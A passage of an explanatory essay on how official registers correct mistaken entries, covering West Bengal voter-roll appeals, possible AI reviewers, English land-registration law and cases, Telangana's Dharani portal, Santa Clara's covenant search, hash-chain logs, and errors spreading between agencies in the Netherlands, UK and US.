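Working through 6 million flags would still take more than six years, but people in later batches would stay on the roll while they waited, instead of losing their votes first. Ineligible people would stay on too. The Commission could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of flags from each rule and starting with the rule that proved most accurate. Checking a few hundred cases before sending any notices would probably also have exposed the faulty conversion of the 2002 rolls.

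Another remedy is to review every removal, even if no one appeals, so that people who can't read a notice get the same check as people with lawyers. With the present tribunals, this would lengthen the queue from 6.3 years to 7.7, because it would add everyone who had not appealed. Grouping cases by the rule that flagged them could save much of that time. A judge could decide once that a one-letter difference in the spelling of a name does not disprove identity, and staff could then restore everyone removed for that reason alone.

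A court can also reduce the harm without shortening the queue. In April the lawyer Kapil Sibal asked the Supreme Court to allow interim orders where a removal looked plainly wrong, according to Verdictum. A former deputy election commissioner went further in National Herald's *Election Commission must allow 27 lakh voters in West Bengal to vote* (2026), proposing "inclusion first, verification later". Some ineligible people would have voted under that proposal. The state could still have removed them afterwards, but no tribunal can restore an eligible person's vote after the election.

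On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear appeals by removed voters first and defer those against inclusions, which it said did "not involve any urgency". It also ordered the Commission to add tribunals and find more accessible premises, according to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*. Appeals from Kolkata were to come first because of its municipal elections, and the Commission had a week to identify them, according to Webindia123's *WB SIR : SC directs tribunals to prioritise appeals of deleted voters* (2026).

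The order is sensible because a voter who is wrongly on the roll loses nothing by waiting. At 965 decisions a day, it cuts the longest wait for a removed voter from about ten and a half years to six. It came too late for most people in Kolkata, where The Wire had reported that voting would take place in December. Counsel said more than 200,000 voters there had been removed from the roll, and their appeals alone would occupy all 19 tribunals for about seven months. Priority also doesn't help people who never appealed.

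### AI reviewers

AI could read the files much faster than the tribunals can. At a hypothetical rate of one minute per file, 1,000 copies of a model running at once would read 2.1 million appeals in 35 hours. The Supreme Court has ruled that only judges may decide these appeals, so a model could at most sort the files or recommend a result unless the court changed its order.

Speed is of little help if the reviewer repeats the original mistake. Suppose that 1 million genuine voters appeal and an AI system wrongly rejects 5% of them, or 50,000. A second system with the same error rate checks the rejections. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the second will repeat only 5% of the first one's mistakes. But if the same files mislead both, it will repeat many more. For two systems with error rate p and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share repeated is:

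P(second wrong | first wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Mistakes the second system repeats | Genuine voters still rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 26,250 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 40,500 |

These figures are invented, but research suggests that the correlation is far from zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models'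 mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

The 60% figure cannot be used directly in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and does not show how often both are wrong. Both studies also predate the best current models. Recent evidence is more limited, although in the 2026 test by the company Seekr, two models from different developers both had trouble telling the right financial statement from similar ones.

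Using a model from another company may therefore help less than giving the reviewer different evidence. If both models read the same faulty digital copy of the 2002 roll, neither will find Anwer's father on it. A reviewer with a photograph of the original page could catch the mistake, and so could a clerk who telephoned Anwer. A keeper can measure the problem by having people decide a random sample of cases without seeing any AI output, then counting how often both models got the same case wrong.

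AI reviewers would be safest if they could recommend restoring a voter but never rejecting one. Suppose that 90% of the 2.09 million waiting appeals deserve to succeed and a model can confidently identify 70% of those. If judges accepted its recommendations, about 1.3 million people would return to the roll, and the tribunals could hear the other 775,000 appeals in a little over two years. The model would also recommend some ineligible people, so judges would need to check a random sample of its recommendations. Without that check, a judge who approved thousands of them a day would not be reviewing the model's work.

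### AI-written challenges

AI can also help people file appeals. Someone else wrote Firoza Bibi's appeal for her, partly in the third person, and it cites a Supreme Court decision on spelling differences. Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force officer whose own appeal is pending, told The Wire that many people he knew had spent thousands of rupees on lawyers. An AI system that could understand spoken Bengali, read photographs of a voter's documents and complete the form would make this help much cheaper. But it might invent a legal precedent or leave out an important fact, and a voter who can't read would not notice.

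If AI helped everyone who was removed to appeal, the queue would grow as much as it would under automatic review. That growth would justify adding tribunals or issuing fewer flags, but not discouraging people with good claims from appealing.

Objections to other people's entries are easier to abuse. Even before current AI, a few people could file them in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that six activists had filed about 89,000 of nearly 100,000 challenges to voter registrations in the US state of Georgia. AI makes it easy to give each objection its own wording and plausible reasons, so clerks can no longer spot a mass filing by its repeated text. If one group filed 100,000 such objections in West Bengal, the tribunals would need more than three months to decide them, even if all were baseless.

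Banning AI-written appeals would mainly hurt people who cannot write their own, and tribunals could not reliably detect AI writing anyway. A better rule would let voters file appeals about their own entries with any help they like, but require anyone objecting to another voter's entry to identify themselves and provide evidence about that particular person. If the only evidence is a mismatch found by software, the tribunal should reject the objection without calling the voter to a hearing. Limiting how many objections each filer can make would also help, provided the limit applied to officials as well as private objectors.

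## Changing the entry: who may do it, when, and with what effect

Once a tribunal or the keeper accepts that an entry is wrong, someone still has to change it, and how easily they can do so depends on who the change would harm. Removing the £12,000 debt from 11 Mill Lane harms nobody, so an official could do it the same day. Adding the debt to number 17, where it belongs, may harm someone who bought that house after a search showed no debt. That buyer should be told beforehand and have a chance to respond.

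Removing the debt from number 11 is a clerical correction, which fixes a slip without taking anything from anyone. Rectification takes something away from a person who holds under the entry, so it has more legal safeguards.

In March 2026, HM Land Registry introduced an online form that anyone can use to report errors. It aims to complete corrections within 20 working days (HM Land Registry, *We’re making it easier and quicker to report an error*, 2026). Staff may ask for a formal application instead (HM Land Registry, *How to report an error*, 2026), because the procedures for notifying other people and hearing their objections start only with one (HM Land Registry, *Practice guide 39*). The registrar then writes to the owners and lenders whom the correction would affect, and they have until noon on the fifteenth working day to respond. Since January 2012, anyone has been able to apply,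 even a person with no interest in the land.

The registrar can correct the register but not the deeds behind it. If a seller's lawyer writes the wrong plot number in a deed and software copies it into the register, the register contains no mistake in the legal sense, and the owner needs a court or tribunal to correct the deed. The registrar has more freedom to correct mistakes in the papers applicants send in. Under rule 130 of *The Land Registration Rules 2003* (2003), the registrar's correction of a clerical slip always takes effect as if the applicant had made it. A correction of any other mistake has that effect only if everyone with an interest asked for it or agreed to it.

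### Schedule 4 as a series of questions

Schedule 4 to the *Land Registration Act 2002* governs changes to the register of title in England and Wales. A court or the registrar can work through it as five questions:

1. Does the register contain a mistake? If the entry was right when somebody made it and has since gone out of date, changing it is an update, and the remaining questions do not arise.
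2. Would the correction harm a registered owner's title? If not, it is not rectification, and the owner's special protection does not apply.
3. Is that owner in possession of the land? If not, go to question 5.
4. Has the owner agreed to the change, or caused or substantially contributed to the mistake by fraud or lack of proper care? If not, would it be unjust for some other reason to leave the mistake alone? If the answer to all of these is no, the entry stays.
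5. Do exceptional circumstances justify leaving the entry as it is? If not, the court or registrar must correct it.

In an invented example, a machine-learning model redraws the plans of two neighbouring houses from old deeds and mistakenly moves Grace's garage into Tom's title. Correcting the register would return the garage to Grace but reduce what Tom owns. Whether it is corrected depends on the other facts.

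| Further facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Grace still parks in the garage | Grace gets it back, unless there are exceptional circumstances |
| Tom has taken over the garage and did nothing wrong | Tom keeps it, unless that would be unjust |
| Tom has taken over the garage, after sending the registry a plan he should have known was wrong | Grace gets it back, unless there are exceptional circumstances |
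| Tom has let the garage to a tenant and did nothing wrong | Tom keeps it, unless that would be unjust, because the tenant's possession counts as his |

If the model had moved the line only a few centimetres, and the correction showed the general boundary more accurately, HM Land Registry would not treat the correction as harming Tom.

When Tom is in possession and blameless, Grace has to show that refusing to correct the register would be positively unjust, not merely that correcting it would be fair. Falcon Chambers' *Not positively unjust* describes the test this way and calls it a high hurdle. She might meet the test if the garage were her only way of reaching the road.

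Cooper questions why someone in Tom's position should have this protection when he never relied on the register. In a case from Deptford in London, Dobkins bought a shop that was not yet on the register. He and the seller wrongly believed that it included an annexe, and the registry then mistakenly included the annexe in his title. A court removed it, but he received compensation even though the register could not have misled him before he bought. Under Scottish legislation of 2012, the registry removes mistaken entries of this kind administratively and pays no compensation. That approach suits mistakes that software makes unprompted. If Tom received a garage he never expected or paid for, returning it quickly deprives him of nothing he bargained for.

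### What counts as a mistake

The Act does not define "mistake", though whether something counts as one can decide whether an owner has any protection. The Court of Appeal case *NRAM Ltd v Evans* (2017) arose from a mortgage that Mr and Mrs Evans gave Northern Rock in 2004 as security for a £197,000 loan. A year later the bank replaced that loan with a new one, which had a new account number but the same mortgage as security. In 2014 the couple's solicitors asked the bank, by then called NRAM, to remove the mortgage, and mentioned only the old account. An employee saw that the couple had repaid that account, missed the new one, and sent the registry an electronic discharge, so the registry removed the mortgage.

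The trial judge cancelled the discharge because the bank had issued it by mistake. On appeal, Lord Justice Kitchin held that the register itself had never contained a mistake. He adopted a test from the textbooks, which compares what the registrar did with what the registrar would have done had he known the true facts at the time. The discharge was still valid when the registry removed the mortgage, so the removal was correct.

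The test separates void documents from voidable ones. A forged deed is void, meaning it never had any effect, so registering it is a mistake. A deed that an owner signed because somebody lied to her is usually voidable, meaning it is valid until she has it set aside. Registering it before then is not a mistake, and changing the entry afterwards only brings the register up to date.

The Evanses therefore lost the protection that Schedule 4 gives to owners in possession and could not claim an indemnity. The distinction can produce odd results for victims of fraud. If a fraudster forges one owner's signature and tricks her neighbour into signing, only the first owner can have the entry corrected as a mistake. Kitchin quoted a textbook that reports this outcome being called "outrageous", but he considered the distinction principled. He reasoned that if later events could turn a correct entry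 into a mistake, the register would not be a complete and accurate statement at any given time. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on the land registration consequences* describes a later appeal in which the court applied the same reasoning to a court order obtained by fraud. The order was valid on its face when the registrar acted on it, so registering it was not a mistake.

A person who challenges an entry made by software does not have to prove that a learned model malfunctioned, because the test compares the entry with the true facts. But she does need to know where the error arose. The register contained no mistake if a lender sent a discharge for the wrong loan and software carried it out, but it did contain one if the lender sent the right discharge and software applied it to the wrong house. The two entries would look identical, so she could tell which had happened only from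 the stored instruction.

### How far back a correction reaches

Other people may acquire rights while an entry is wrong. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 4 allows a correction to change the priority of competing interests "for the future", and lawyers disagreed about what those words meant until *Gold Harp Properties Ltd v Macleod and Others* (2014).

The claimants in the dispute held 135-year leases of the roof space of a house in Kensington. A Mr Ralph wanted to develop the space, and his son bought the freehold. When the claimants paid their ground rent late, bailiffs purported to end the leases. They had no right to do so, but the registry accepted their letter and closed the leasehold titles in August 2009. The son had by then granted a new lease of the whole roof space, which passed to Gold Harp, a company that Mr Ralph controlled.

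The judges all agreed that the old leases should return to the register. Gold Harp argued that they should rank behind its own lease, which would have made them almost worthless. Lord Justice Underhill held that the court could put the old leases first. In his view, "for the future" limits when the claimants can use their priority. They could exclude Gold Harp from the day of the order, but could not treat it as a trespasser for the period before then. If a similar mistake removed a lease in 2020, a new tenant moved in during 2021 and a court restored the old lease in 2026, the old tenant could recover the space in 2026 but could not claim rent for the previous five years.

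Lees, in *Rectification of the register*, agrees with this reading. Under the rival one, a restored lease would outrank only interests created after the correction, so the court would have no real power to change priority. But Lees thinks the judgment gives too little weight to reliance. A buyer relies on the register not showing an old lease as much as on it showing the seller's name, and might never have bought if the lease had been there. Gold Harp's connection with Mr Ralph makes the result feel fair, but the rule could also apply against a stranger who had checked the register carefully.

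The courts have also disagreed about whether a mistake in one entry also allows a court to correct a later entry that depends on it. Suppose a forger takes Ann's house, and the person then registered as owner mortgages it to a bank. In a case involving Barclays Bank, the Court of Appeal took the narrow view that such a mortgage is not itself a mistake, though it left the law unsettled. Other decisions have allowed the correction to extend to the mortgage. Lees counts three legal routes to that result and complains that nobody can predict which one a court will take.

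Whichever route it takes, a court can't backdate a change to the register. In the Evans case, the judge had restored the mortgage "as if it had never been removed". The Court of Appeal struck out those words and noted that paragraph 8, even where it applies, gives no power to backdate a change.

### When an entry should become final

New Zealand starts from the opposite presumption. Under *Frazer v Walker*, an honest registered owner normally keeps the land even after a forgery. The Land Transfer Act 2017, in force since November 2018, added a narrow exception. A person who has lost land through a void or voidable document can ask the High Court to restore it, but the court may do so only if leaving the new owner on the register would be manifestly unjust.

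Forgery is not enough by itself, since the exception would then replace the rule. The judge can consider who occupies the land, how long each side has held it, what they have built there, and whether money would be adequate compensation. An owner who lost a rented flat to an honest family would probably fail, but one who still lived in her childhood home, which the new owner had never visited, would have a much better case. The applicant has six months to apply from when she learned, or should have learned, of the loss, and the court can't take the land from a later buyer who acted in good faith.

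The English rules contain no such deadline, although the Law Commission's *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* (2018) proposed one. Under the proposal, changes would be possible only in very limited circumstances after ten years, according to Field Court Chambers' *The Law Commission's recommendations for updating the Land Registration Act 2002*. The Commission also wanted "mistake" to include later mistakes that flow from an original one, which would settle part of the uncertainty that troubles Lees. The government responded in March 2021, according to the Law Commission's project page, *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002*, but Schedule 4 still has no time limit.

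The case for finality grows stronger over time, as witnesses die and papers disappear. The person on the register may have extended the house, borrowed against it and raised children there. Buyers also have less to investigate if they know that old claims have expired.

But a deadline does most harm to people who never knew about the mistake. Northern Ireland's Department of Finance observes that owners often discover errors in a registration only when they sell or remortgage. In a hypothetical register where an owner has a 5% chance of doing either in any year, the chance that a mistake goes ten years without such a check is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 10% a year, it is still about 35%. A deadline that ran from the date of the entry would therefore protect a large share of mistakes from correction before anyone had a reason to look for them.

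Automation worsens the problem, because a software fault could be discovered in its eleventh year, after thousands of wrong entries had become final. New Zealand's deadline, which depends on what the applicant knew or should have known, handles this better. A ten-year limit would be more defensible if it ran from the date the keeper wrote to the person who stood to lose, and did not apply to entries nobody told her about.

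### Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana shows what can happen when a government restricts corrections before it has checked the records. Under a 1971 law, the tahsildar, the revenue officer for a group of villages, could correct the record of rights in farmland. A landholder who disagreed could appeal to a revenue divisional officer and then ask a more senior official to review the decision. Many people distrusted this system because local officials could delay a change or make a false one in return for a bribe.

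In 2020 the state government, led by K. Chandrashekar Rao, replaced that law. It abolished the post of village revenue officer, closed the revenue courts and sent their pending cases to temporary tribunals. In October it launched Dharani, an online portal on which a tahsildar could register a sale and update the land record in one appointment. Dharani was a conventional database with fixed rules, not a learned model. For sales of land with a clean record, the single appointment replaced two slow procedures.

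The change left very few ways to correct a wrong land record. The new law provided no ordinary appeal against an entry, and tahsildars could no longer correct mistakes on their own authority. A farmer whose field appeared under somebody else's name, or on the list of land that nobody may sell, had to apply online to the district collector, the head of the district administration. If the portal had no category for her problem, she had to go to a civil court. In the meantime she might have no passbook, the document that proves a farmer's holding, and without it she could not collect the state's per-acre payment to farmers who owned land.

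Dharani took its data from a hurried update of the land records that began in 2017, so it started with many old errors. Applications piled up in the collectors' offices, and the portal became an issue in the 2023 state election, which the Congress party won after promising to abolish it. In early 2024 the new government temporarily gave tahsildars and other local officials the power to make corrections, to help clear more than 200,000 pending applications.

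The Bhu Bharati Act, which took effect in April 2025, made local correction permanent again. Tahsildars and revenue divisional officers can correct the record within set limits, and a landholder can appeal to a higher officer. The Act also provides for land tribunals and for survey maps to accompany sales, so that a buyer can see the land's location as well as its area.

Restoring appeals has not corrected the records. In *Agri Land Re-Survey Exposes Huge Discrepancies In Land Records*, Reddy (2026) reports that a pilot resurvey of farmland in one village in Sangareddy district found glaring differences between the land people hold and the land in the revenue records. Sources told Reddy that a major cause was that when someone sold part of a holding, officials created a new subdivision for the buyer without deleting that land from the seller's account. Reddy writes that neither the 2020 law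 nor its successor provided an effective way to resolve all such discrepancies.

If a farmer who owns five acres sells two, the record should show three acres for the seller and two for the buyer. If the official fails to delete the two sold acres from the seller's entry, the record shows seven acres on a five-acre field. An appeal is unlikely to expose the error, because the buyer's entry is correct and the seller's errs in the seller's favor. The error may instead harm a lender who later accepts all five acres as security.

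The keeper could find many of these errors without waiting for anyone to appeal. A fixed rule could add up the recorded holdings in each surveyed field and flag every total larger than the field. An official would still need to read the papers to find which holding was too large, since the cause might be an inheritance or a bad measurement instead of a sale. Evidence from one village also can't show how common the errors are across the state, but a search for one known cause would show officials where to look next.

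### Correcting thousands of entries at once

Once a keeper discovers that a model or rule is faulty, it can list every entry the software made and reopen them as a group. For that, it must have saved the following for each entry:

- an image of the source document and the text or data that the software took from it
- the version of the model or rules, with any instructions and thresholds
- the score or condition that produced the result
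- the name of any official who approved it
- links to later entries that depended on it

The keeper must also log refusals, because a faulty model may have turned away genuine applicants, who have no entry in the register to reopen. The scanned images matter because HM Land Registry often destroys original documents and keeps electronic copies, so a blurred scan may be the only evidence left.

Suppose a faulty version of a reading tool made 40,000 entries and got 1 in 100 wrong. Staff reread all 40,000 sources with a different method and find the 400 errors. In 340 of these cases, nobody would lose by the correction, so staff can make it and tell the people concerned. In the other 60, a buyer or lender has since acquired an interest and needs notice and a chance to object. The notice should include the old entry, the proposed one and the image of the source, so that the recipient can judge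 the correction. If staff sort the cases first, the registry holds up 60 titles instead of 40,000.

Rules written for single titles make it unnecessarily hard to correct a group of titles whose errors share a cause. HM Land Registry generally wants a formal application for each correction, although the owners may not know that anything is wrong. Possession and fault differ between titles, so a tribunal has to decide those questions separately for each one. But whether the software misread one clerk's 7s is the same question in every case, and 60 separate hearings could produce inconsistent answers. A tribunal could instead rule once on the common cause and then hear only the individual points, without letting one owner's objection delay the other corrections.

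England might not need a new Act to allow this. Schedule 4 lets the registrar correct mistakes without a court order, and paragraph 7 permits rules on the procedure "whether on application or otherwise". Ministers could probably use that power to create a procedure for groups of entries, provided that each owner in possession kept the Schedule's protection.

### Santa Clara County

A project in Santa Clara County, California, shows how a keeper can search a whole archive for one kind of bad text. Many old American deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a property. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remained on record. From 1999 California let homeowners ask for the covenants to be removed, and Santa Clara received only a handful of requests. In 2021 the state told the counties themselves to find and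 redact the covenants.

The county has 24 million deeds. In a pilot, two members of staff read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025, *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*) then worked with the county to search 5.2 million pages from before 1980. Learned models turned each scanned page into text, and Mistral 7B, a small open language model trained on about 3,000 pages that people had labelled, classified the text by whether it contained a covenant. The search took six days, and computing for the language model cost $258. One person reading every page would have taken an estimated ten years, at an estimated cost of $1.4 million.

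On 739 test pages, the model found 99.4% of the covenants and flagged no page without a covenant. A keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without one, partly because "white" is also a surname and a street name. At that rate, the search would have wrongly flagged about 1.5 million pages in the full archive.

The model made no errors on the test pages without a covenant, but there were only roughly 220 of them, because about 7 in 10 test pages contained one. Zero errors in 220 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, and 1.4% of 5.2 million pages is more than 70,000. The county's test pages also all dated from before the 1940s. When Surani and colleagues ran the model on later deeds, it mistook 1970s clauses banning racial discrimination for racial covenants.

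They dealt with this by adding fixed rules to ignore any result in which the model's confidence was below 75% and any clause containing the words "fair housing". They then checked 200 of the remaining flags at random and found two wrong. The true share of wrong flags is therefore probably between 0.3% and 3.6%, or about 20 to 270 of the roughly 7,500 deeds the system identified.

Nobody knows how many covenants it missed. If it missed 0.6%, as in the test, about 45 remain in the archive, and a random check of 10,000 unflagged pages would probably find none of them. The project also left out deeds from before 1902, whose handwriting the software could not read.

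Lawyers for the county must approve every redaction, and had confirmed more than 4,500 covenants when Surani and colleagues wrote. Their review prevents the model's false positives from leading to wrong redactions, but it doesn't catch covenants the model missed. The county could also work quickly because no one loses a right when an unenforceable clause is removed. A similar search for wrongly recorded mortgages would need the same software but far more hearings.

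### Permanent logs and reversible entries

Surani and colleagues quote the legal scholar Carol Rose, who compared removing the covenants from the record books to Stalin deleting a rival from history. They accept that this would be a fair criticism of a law that only erased the words. California's law removes the covenant from the current record but also requires counties to keep the unredacted deed, so a historian can still prove that the covenant existed.

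A keeper should treat its own mistakes the same way. If staff correct an entry by overwriting it, nobody can later work out what a buyer saw on the day she bought, which other entries share the fault, or whether an official changed the record for a bribe. The correction should be a new entry that replaces the old one and leaves it readable in the log.

A hash chain makes such a log hard to falsify. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different code. The keeper calculates each new code from the latest entry and the previous code:

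hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A formula computes each new entry's code from the entry and the previous code. If somebody secretly alters an entry from 2020, its code and every code after it change. Anyone who saved a later code can detect the change.

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers share, so that no single keeper can rewrite it. In 2016, Georgia, the country in the Caucasus, began a project in which its land registry kept its ordinary database and published hashes of its entries on the Bitcoin blockchain. If a court finds that an entry is wrong, the registry can change it and publish a new hash, and the old hash remains as evidence of what the register contained before.

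Other designs would make the blockchain itself the register. Each house would have a digital token, and whoever held the secret key to the token would be the owner. A thief who copied Ann's key could transfer her house in seconds. A judge could declare that she still owned it, but without the thief's key nobody could move the token back. Ann would face the same problem if she lost her key, and so would her heirs if she died without telling anyone where it was.

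Designers can solve this by giving the registrar a master key that overrides the others. The public must then trust the registrar to use the key properly, as it does with an ordinary register. The blockchain then adds only a permanent log, which the keeper of a register can have without representing houses as tokens.

A permanent log also doesn't show that an entry was correct when it was made. If North Carolina had stored its deeds on a blockchain, the chain would have proved exactly when the false deed to Craig Adams's house was filed, but the deed would still have been false. Publishing personal details on a chain that nobody can erase would create a new harm, so a keeper should publish only the hashes and hold the documents itself, where a court can still order it to act.

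## Getting a correction to every copy

When a keeper corrects its register, it changes only its own copy. Other offices may still hold the old entry or act on conclusions they drew from it, and some may send the old entry back to the keeper.

In an invented example, the death certificate that removed Maria Jones from the land register also reaches an identity register. That register sends a nightly list of new deaths to the pension office. The pension office sends a monthly list to the city council, which is Jones's landlord. All three use fixed rules.

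| Day | Identity register | Pension office | City council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks Maria dead | Lists her as alive | Lists her as alive |
| 2 | Dead | Copies the entry and stops her pension | Alive |
| 30 | Dead | Dead | Copies the entry and flags her flat for possible fraud |
| 40 | Corrects the entry after she visits | Still dead | Still dead, flat still flagged |
| 45 | Alive | Restores her pension after she shows a letter | Still dead, flat still flagged |
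| 60 | Receives the council's list of dead tenants and marks her dead again | Alive until the nightly update | Still dead, flat still flagged |

The correction on day 40 did not reach the pension office because the nightly list could not show that a reported death was a mistake. Even if the council had corrected Maria's status, the fraud flag might have stayed, because it was a separate entry. On day 60 the register treated its own old error as a new report from the council.

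The offices could prevent this by reporting cancellations as well as deaths, linking each flag to the entry it is based on, and recording where each entry first came from. The register's software could then reject any report that traced back to an entry it had already cancelled.

### Ron Kowsoleea

Ron Kowsoleea, a Dutch businessman, had this problem for 13 years. A drug addict regularly gave Kowsoleea's name as his own, and officials recorded the man's offences under that name in conventional databases. The Nationale ombudsman (2009), who investigates complaints about the Dutch government, found 43 criminal entries against Kowsoleea, mostly for hard drugs. The databases also classified him as a hard-drug user and an undesirable alien.

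In 2003 investigators looking for laundered drug money searched his home in front of his children, aged three and seven. They took the business papers that could have proved his innocence and returned them only after he threatened legal action. A prosecutor reportedly suggested that he take a new identity because the databases were so hard to clean up. According to the campaign group Privacy First, the false data remained after a court ordered a correction.

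The government accepted in a reply to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2009) that officials should have removed the drug-user entry sooner. It also accepted that they could have recorded his acquittal earlier and marked the drug cases as identity fraud. It disputed other parts of the ombudsman's report.

According to another reply in the records of the Tweede Kamer, jailing the impostor did not remove his aliases from the systems. By then, two-thirds of police forces had answered a letter about the case, and those forces' systems no longer showed the offences or the drug-user code.

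The impostor did use Kowsoleea's name, so the alias is accurate and therefore difficult to correct. Deleting it could help him use the name again, but leaving it there could get Kowsoleea stopped at a border. The police could keep the alias and attach the impostor's fingerprints or photograph and a warning that the name belongs to an innocent person, but every copy of the alias would need that warning.

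In 2025 auditors found at least 867 Dutch criminal cases registered under the wrong name, including 141 for serious violent or sexual offences, according to Dutch News' *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors* (2025). That November the justice ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that it had found four more cases. In two of them, people had served someone else's sentence.

The ministry also admitted that its data agency, Justid, had changed names in the shared criminal justice database without legal authority. Justid did this to protect innocent people, and the practice ended in 2017. Under the new framework, Justid may correct obvious slips and official name changes, but other errors need a judge to revise the conviction. This stops officials from rewriting judgments, but an innocent person may remain listed as an offender while she waits for the court. Letting Justid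 mark the name as disputed straight away, like an objection entry in a German land register, would protect her without changing the judgment.

### Child benefit and travel records

An exact copy can also mislead an office that uses it for a new purpose. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began using Home Office travel records to look for people who had moved abroad but still claimed child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what went wrong.

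The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who cancelled their trips. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that a child in one affected family had a seizure before departure. The records did not yet include ferries or trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear to have stayed there. In Northern Ireland, many people fly home to Dublin and cross the land border.

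The matching used a fixed criterion, an apparent absence of more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data were imperfect. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for recent UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check from the full scheme because the temporary staff it used lacked the experience to do it. The travel history HMRC searched also grew from one year to five, which nobody had planned.

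HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them for evidence that they lived in the UK. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend the payments.

By April 2026 HMRC had found 59% of the claimants eligible, or about 14,000 people, and 38% ineligible. Both percentages are uncertain. HMRC had started accepting confirmation by telephone, which may have let some ineligible people through, and it ends payments to people who don't reply, some of whom may have been eligible. Even so, HMRC found thousands of wrong payments using the travel data, and it estimates the gross savings at £60 million.

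HMRC originally gave the suspended claimants a month to send documents. After complaints, it gave them four more weeks, accepted confirmation by telephone and restored 5,327 payments automatically after payroll checks. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the eligible cases, leaving about 1,000 eligible claimants still waiting. By April it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. Since restarting the scheme in March 2026, it has given people a month to respond before suspending payment, restored the initial payroll check, and added ferry and Channel Tunnel data.

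HMRC's decision to clear a family does not by itself add the missing return journey to the Home Office's records. Another office searching the same data could make the same mistake unless HMRC passes on what it learned.

### Citizenship checks on voters

US agencies use the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, SAVE used to cover mainly noncitizens, naturalised citizens and some children born abroad to US citizens, and agencies could look up only one name at a time. In 2025 the government expanded its data and let states check whole voter lists. SAVE compares entries in different databases, apparently using fixed rules. A Justice Department official quoted in NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) said officials had checked 47.5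 million voter records by December 2025.

Some of the citizenship data comes from Social Security, which may have recorded a person's status years before she became a citizen. The old entry could be harmless in a pension file, but a voter could lose her registration because of it.

Texas ran its 18 million voter registrations through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 people as potential noncitizens. The Texas Tribune reported that the state sent their names to the counties without first checking its own driving licence records, which contain many people's proof of citizenship. Flagged voters had 30 days to answer a letter. One citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he missed the deadline because getting a new passport took too long.

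Reporters found errors involving at least 87 voters in 29 Texas counties, according to The Texas Tribune. In Duval County, all three people SAVE had flagged were citizens. The 87 are about 3% of the people flagged, but the true share is probably higher because the count leaves out citizens who never answered the letter.

Republican officials describe SAVE as a first step that identifies registrations to investigate. A supporter told The Washington Times (2026) that its 98% accuracy rate was pretty good. That rate can't mean that SAVE wrongly flags 2% of the 47.5 million voters checked, because that would be 950,000 people, and the newspaper reported that SAVE had helped flag only a little over 25,000 potential noncitizens by March. A county official who receives a list of flagged voters needs to know what share of them are citizens, which a general accuracy rate does not show.

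### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration shares its death records with other agencies, banks and credit bureaus. It recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them (0.22%) to be wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The Social Security Advisory Board warned that someone wrongly listed as dead may lose a bank account or be unable to get credit or a job.

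When Social Security discovers that it has recorded a living person as dead, it removes the death from its main file and the file it shares. It then gives the person a letter to show to banks, lenders, doctors and others. The person may have to deliver the correction themselves, even though the agency distributed the error automatically.

The auditors examined a random sample of 175 corrected cases from 2020 to 2024. In 45% of them, staff had not properly recorded why the death was entered or removed. This suggests that records are inadequate for between about 9,000 and 12,600 of the 24,219 people wrongly listed as dead. If somebody reports one of these people dead again, staff may have no note showing that the last report was false, which is how Maria Jones could be marked dead a second time.

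More offices are also starting to use the data. The Treasury now has temporary access to the full death file for a system that checks government payments, according to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026). The Treasury reported that the first year of access helped it prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments. But a living person wrongly listed as dead may now have payments from other agencies stopped too.

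### Why known mistakes remain

Staff often know about a mistake and still leave it in place. In 2026, the legal scholars Freilich and Price gave several reasons: public correction procedures get too little support, private ones are weak, institutions communicate badly with each other, and the legal system relies too much on self-interest to get mistakes corrected. They argue that all of these problems stem from lawmakers and scholars treating wrong information as minor compared with wrong rules and wrong decisions.

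Self-interest gets mistakes corrected when one person suffers a large loss and knows the cause, but it works badly when a mistake harms thousands of people a little each, or when the person who could correct it benefits from it. Freilich's *The Use of Bad Data Reveals a Need for Retraction* (Social Science Space, 2024) gives the example of the US government's list of patents on brand-name drugs. The manufacturers supply the list and gain by including patents that don't belong there, because each one makes it harder for a competitor to sell a cheaper version.

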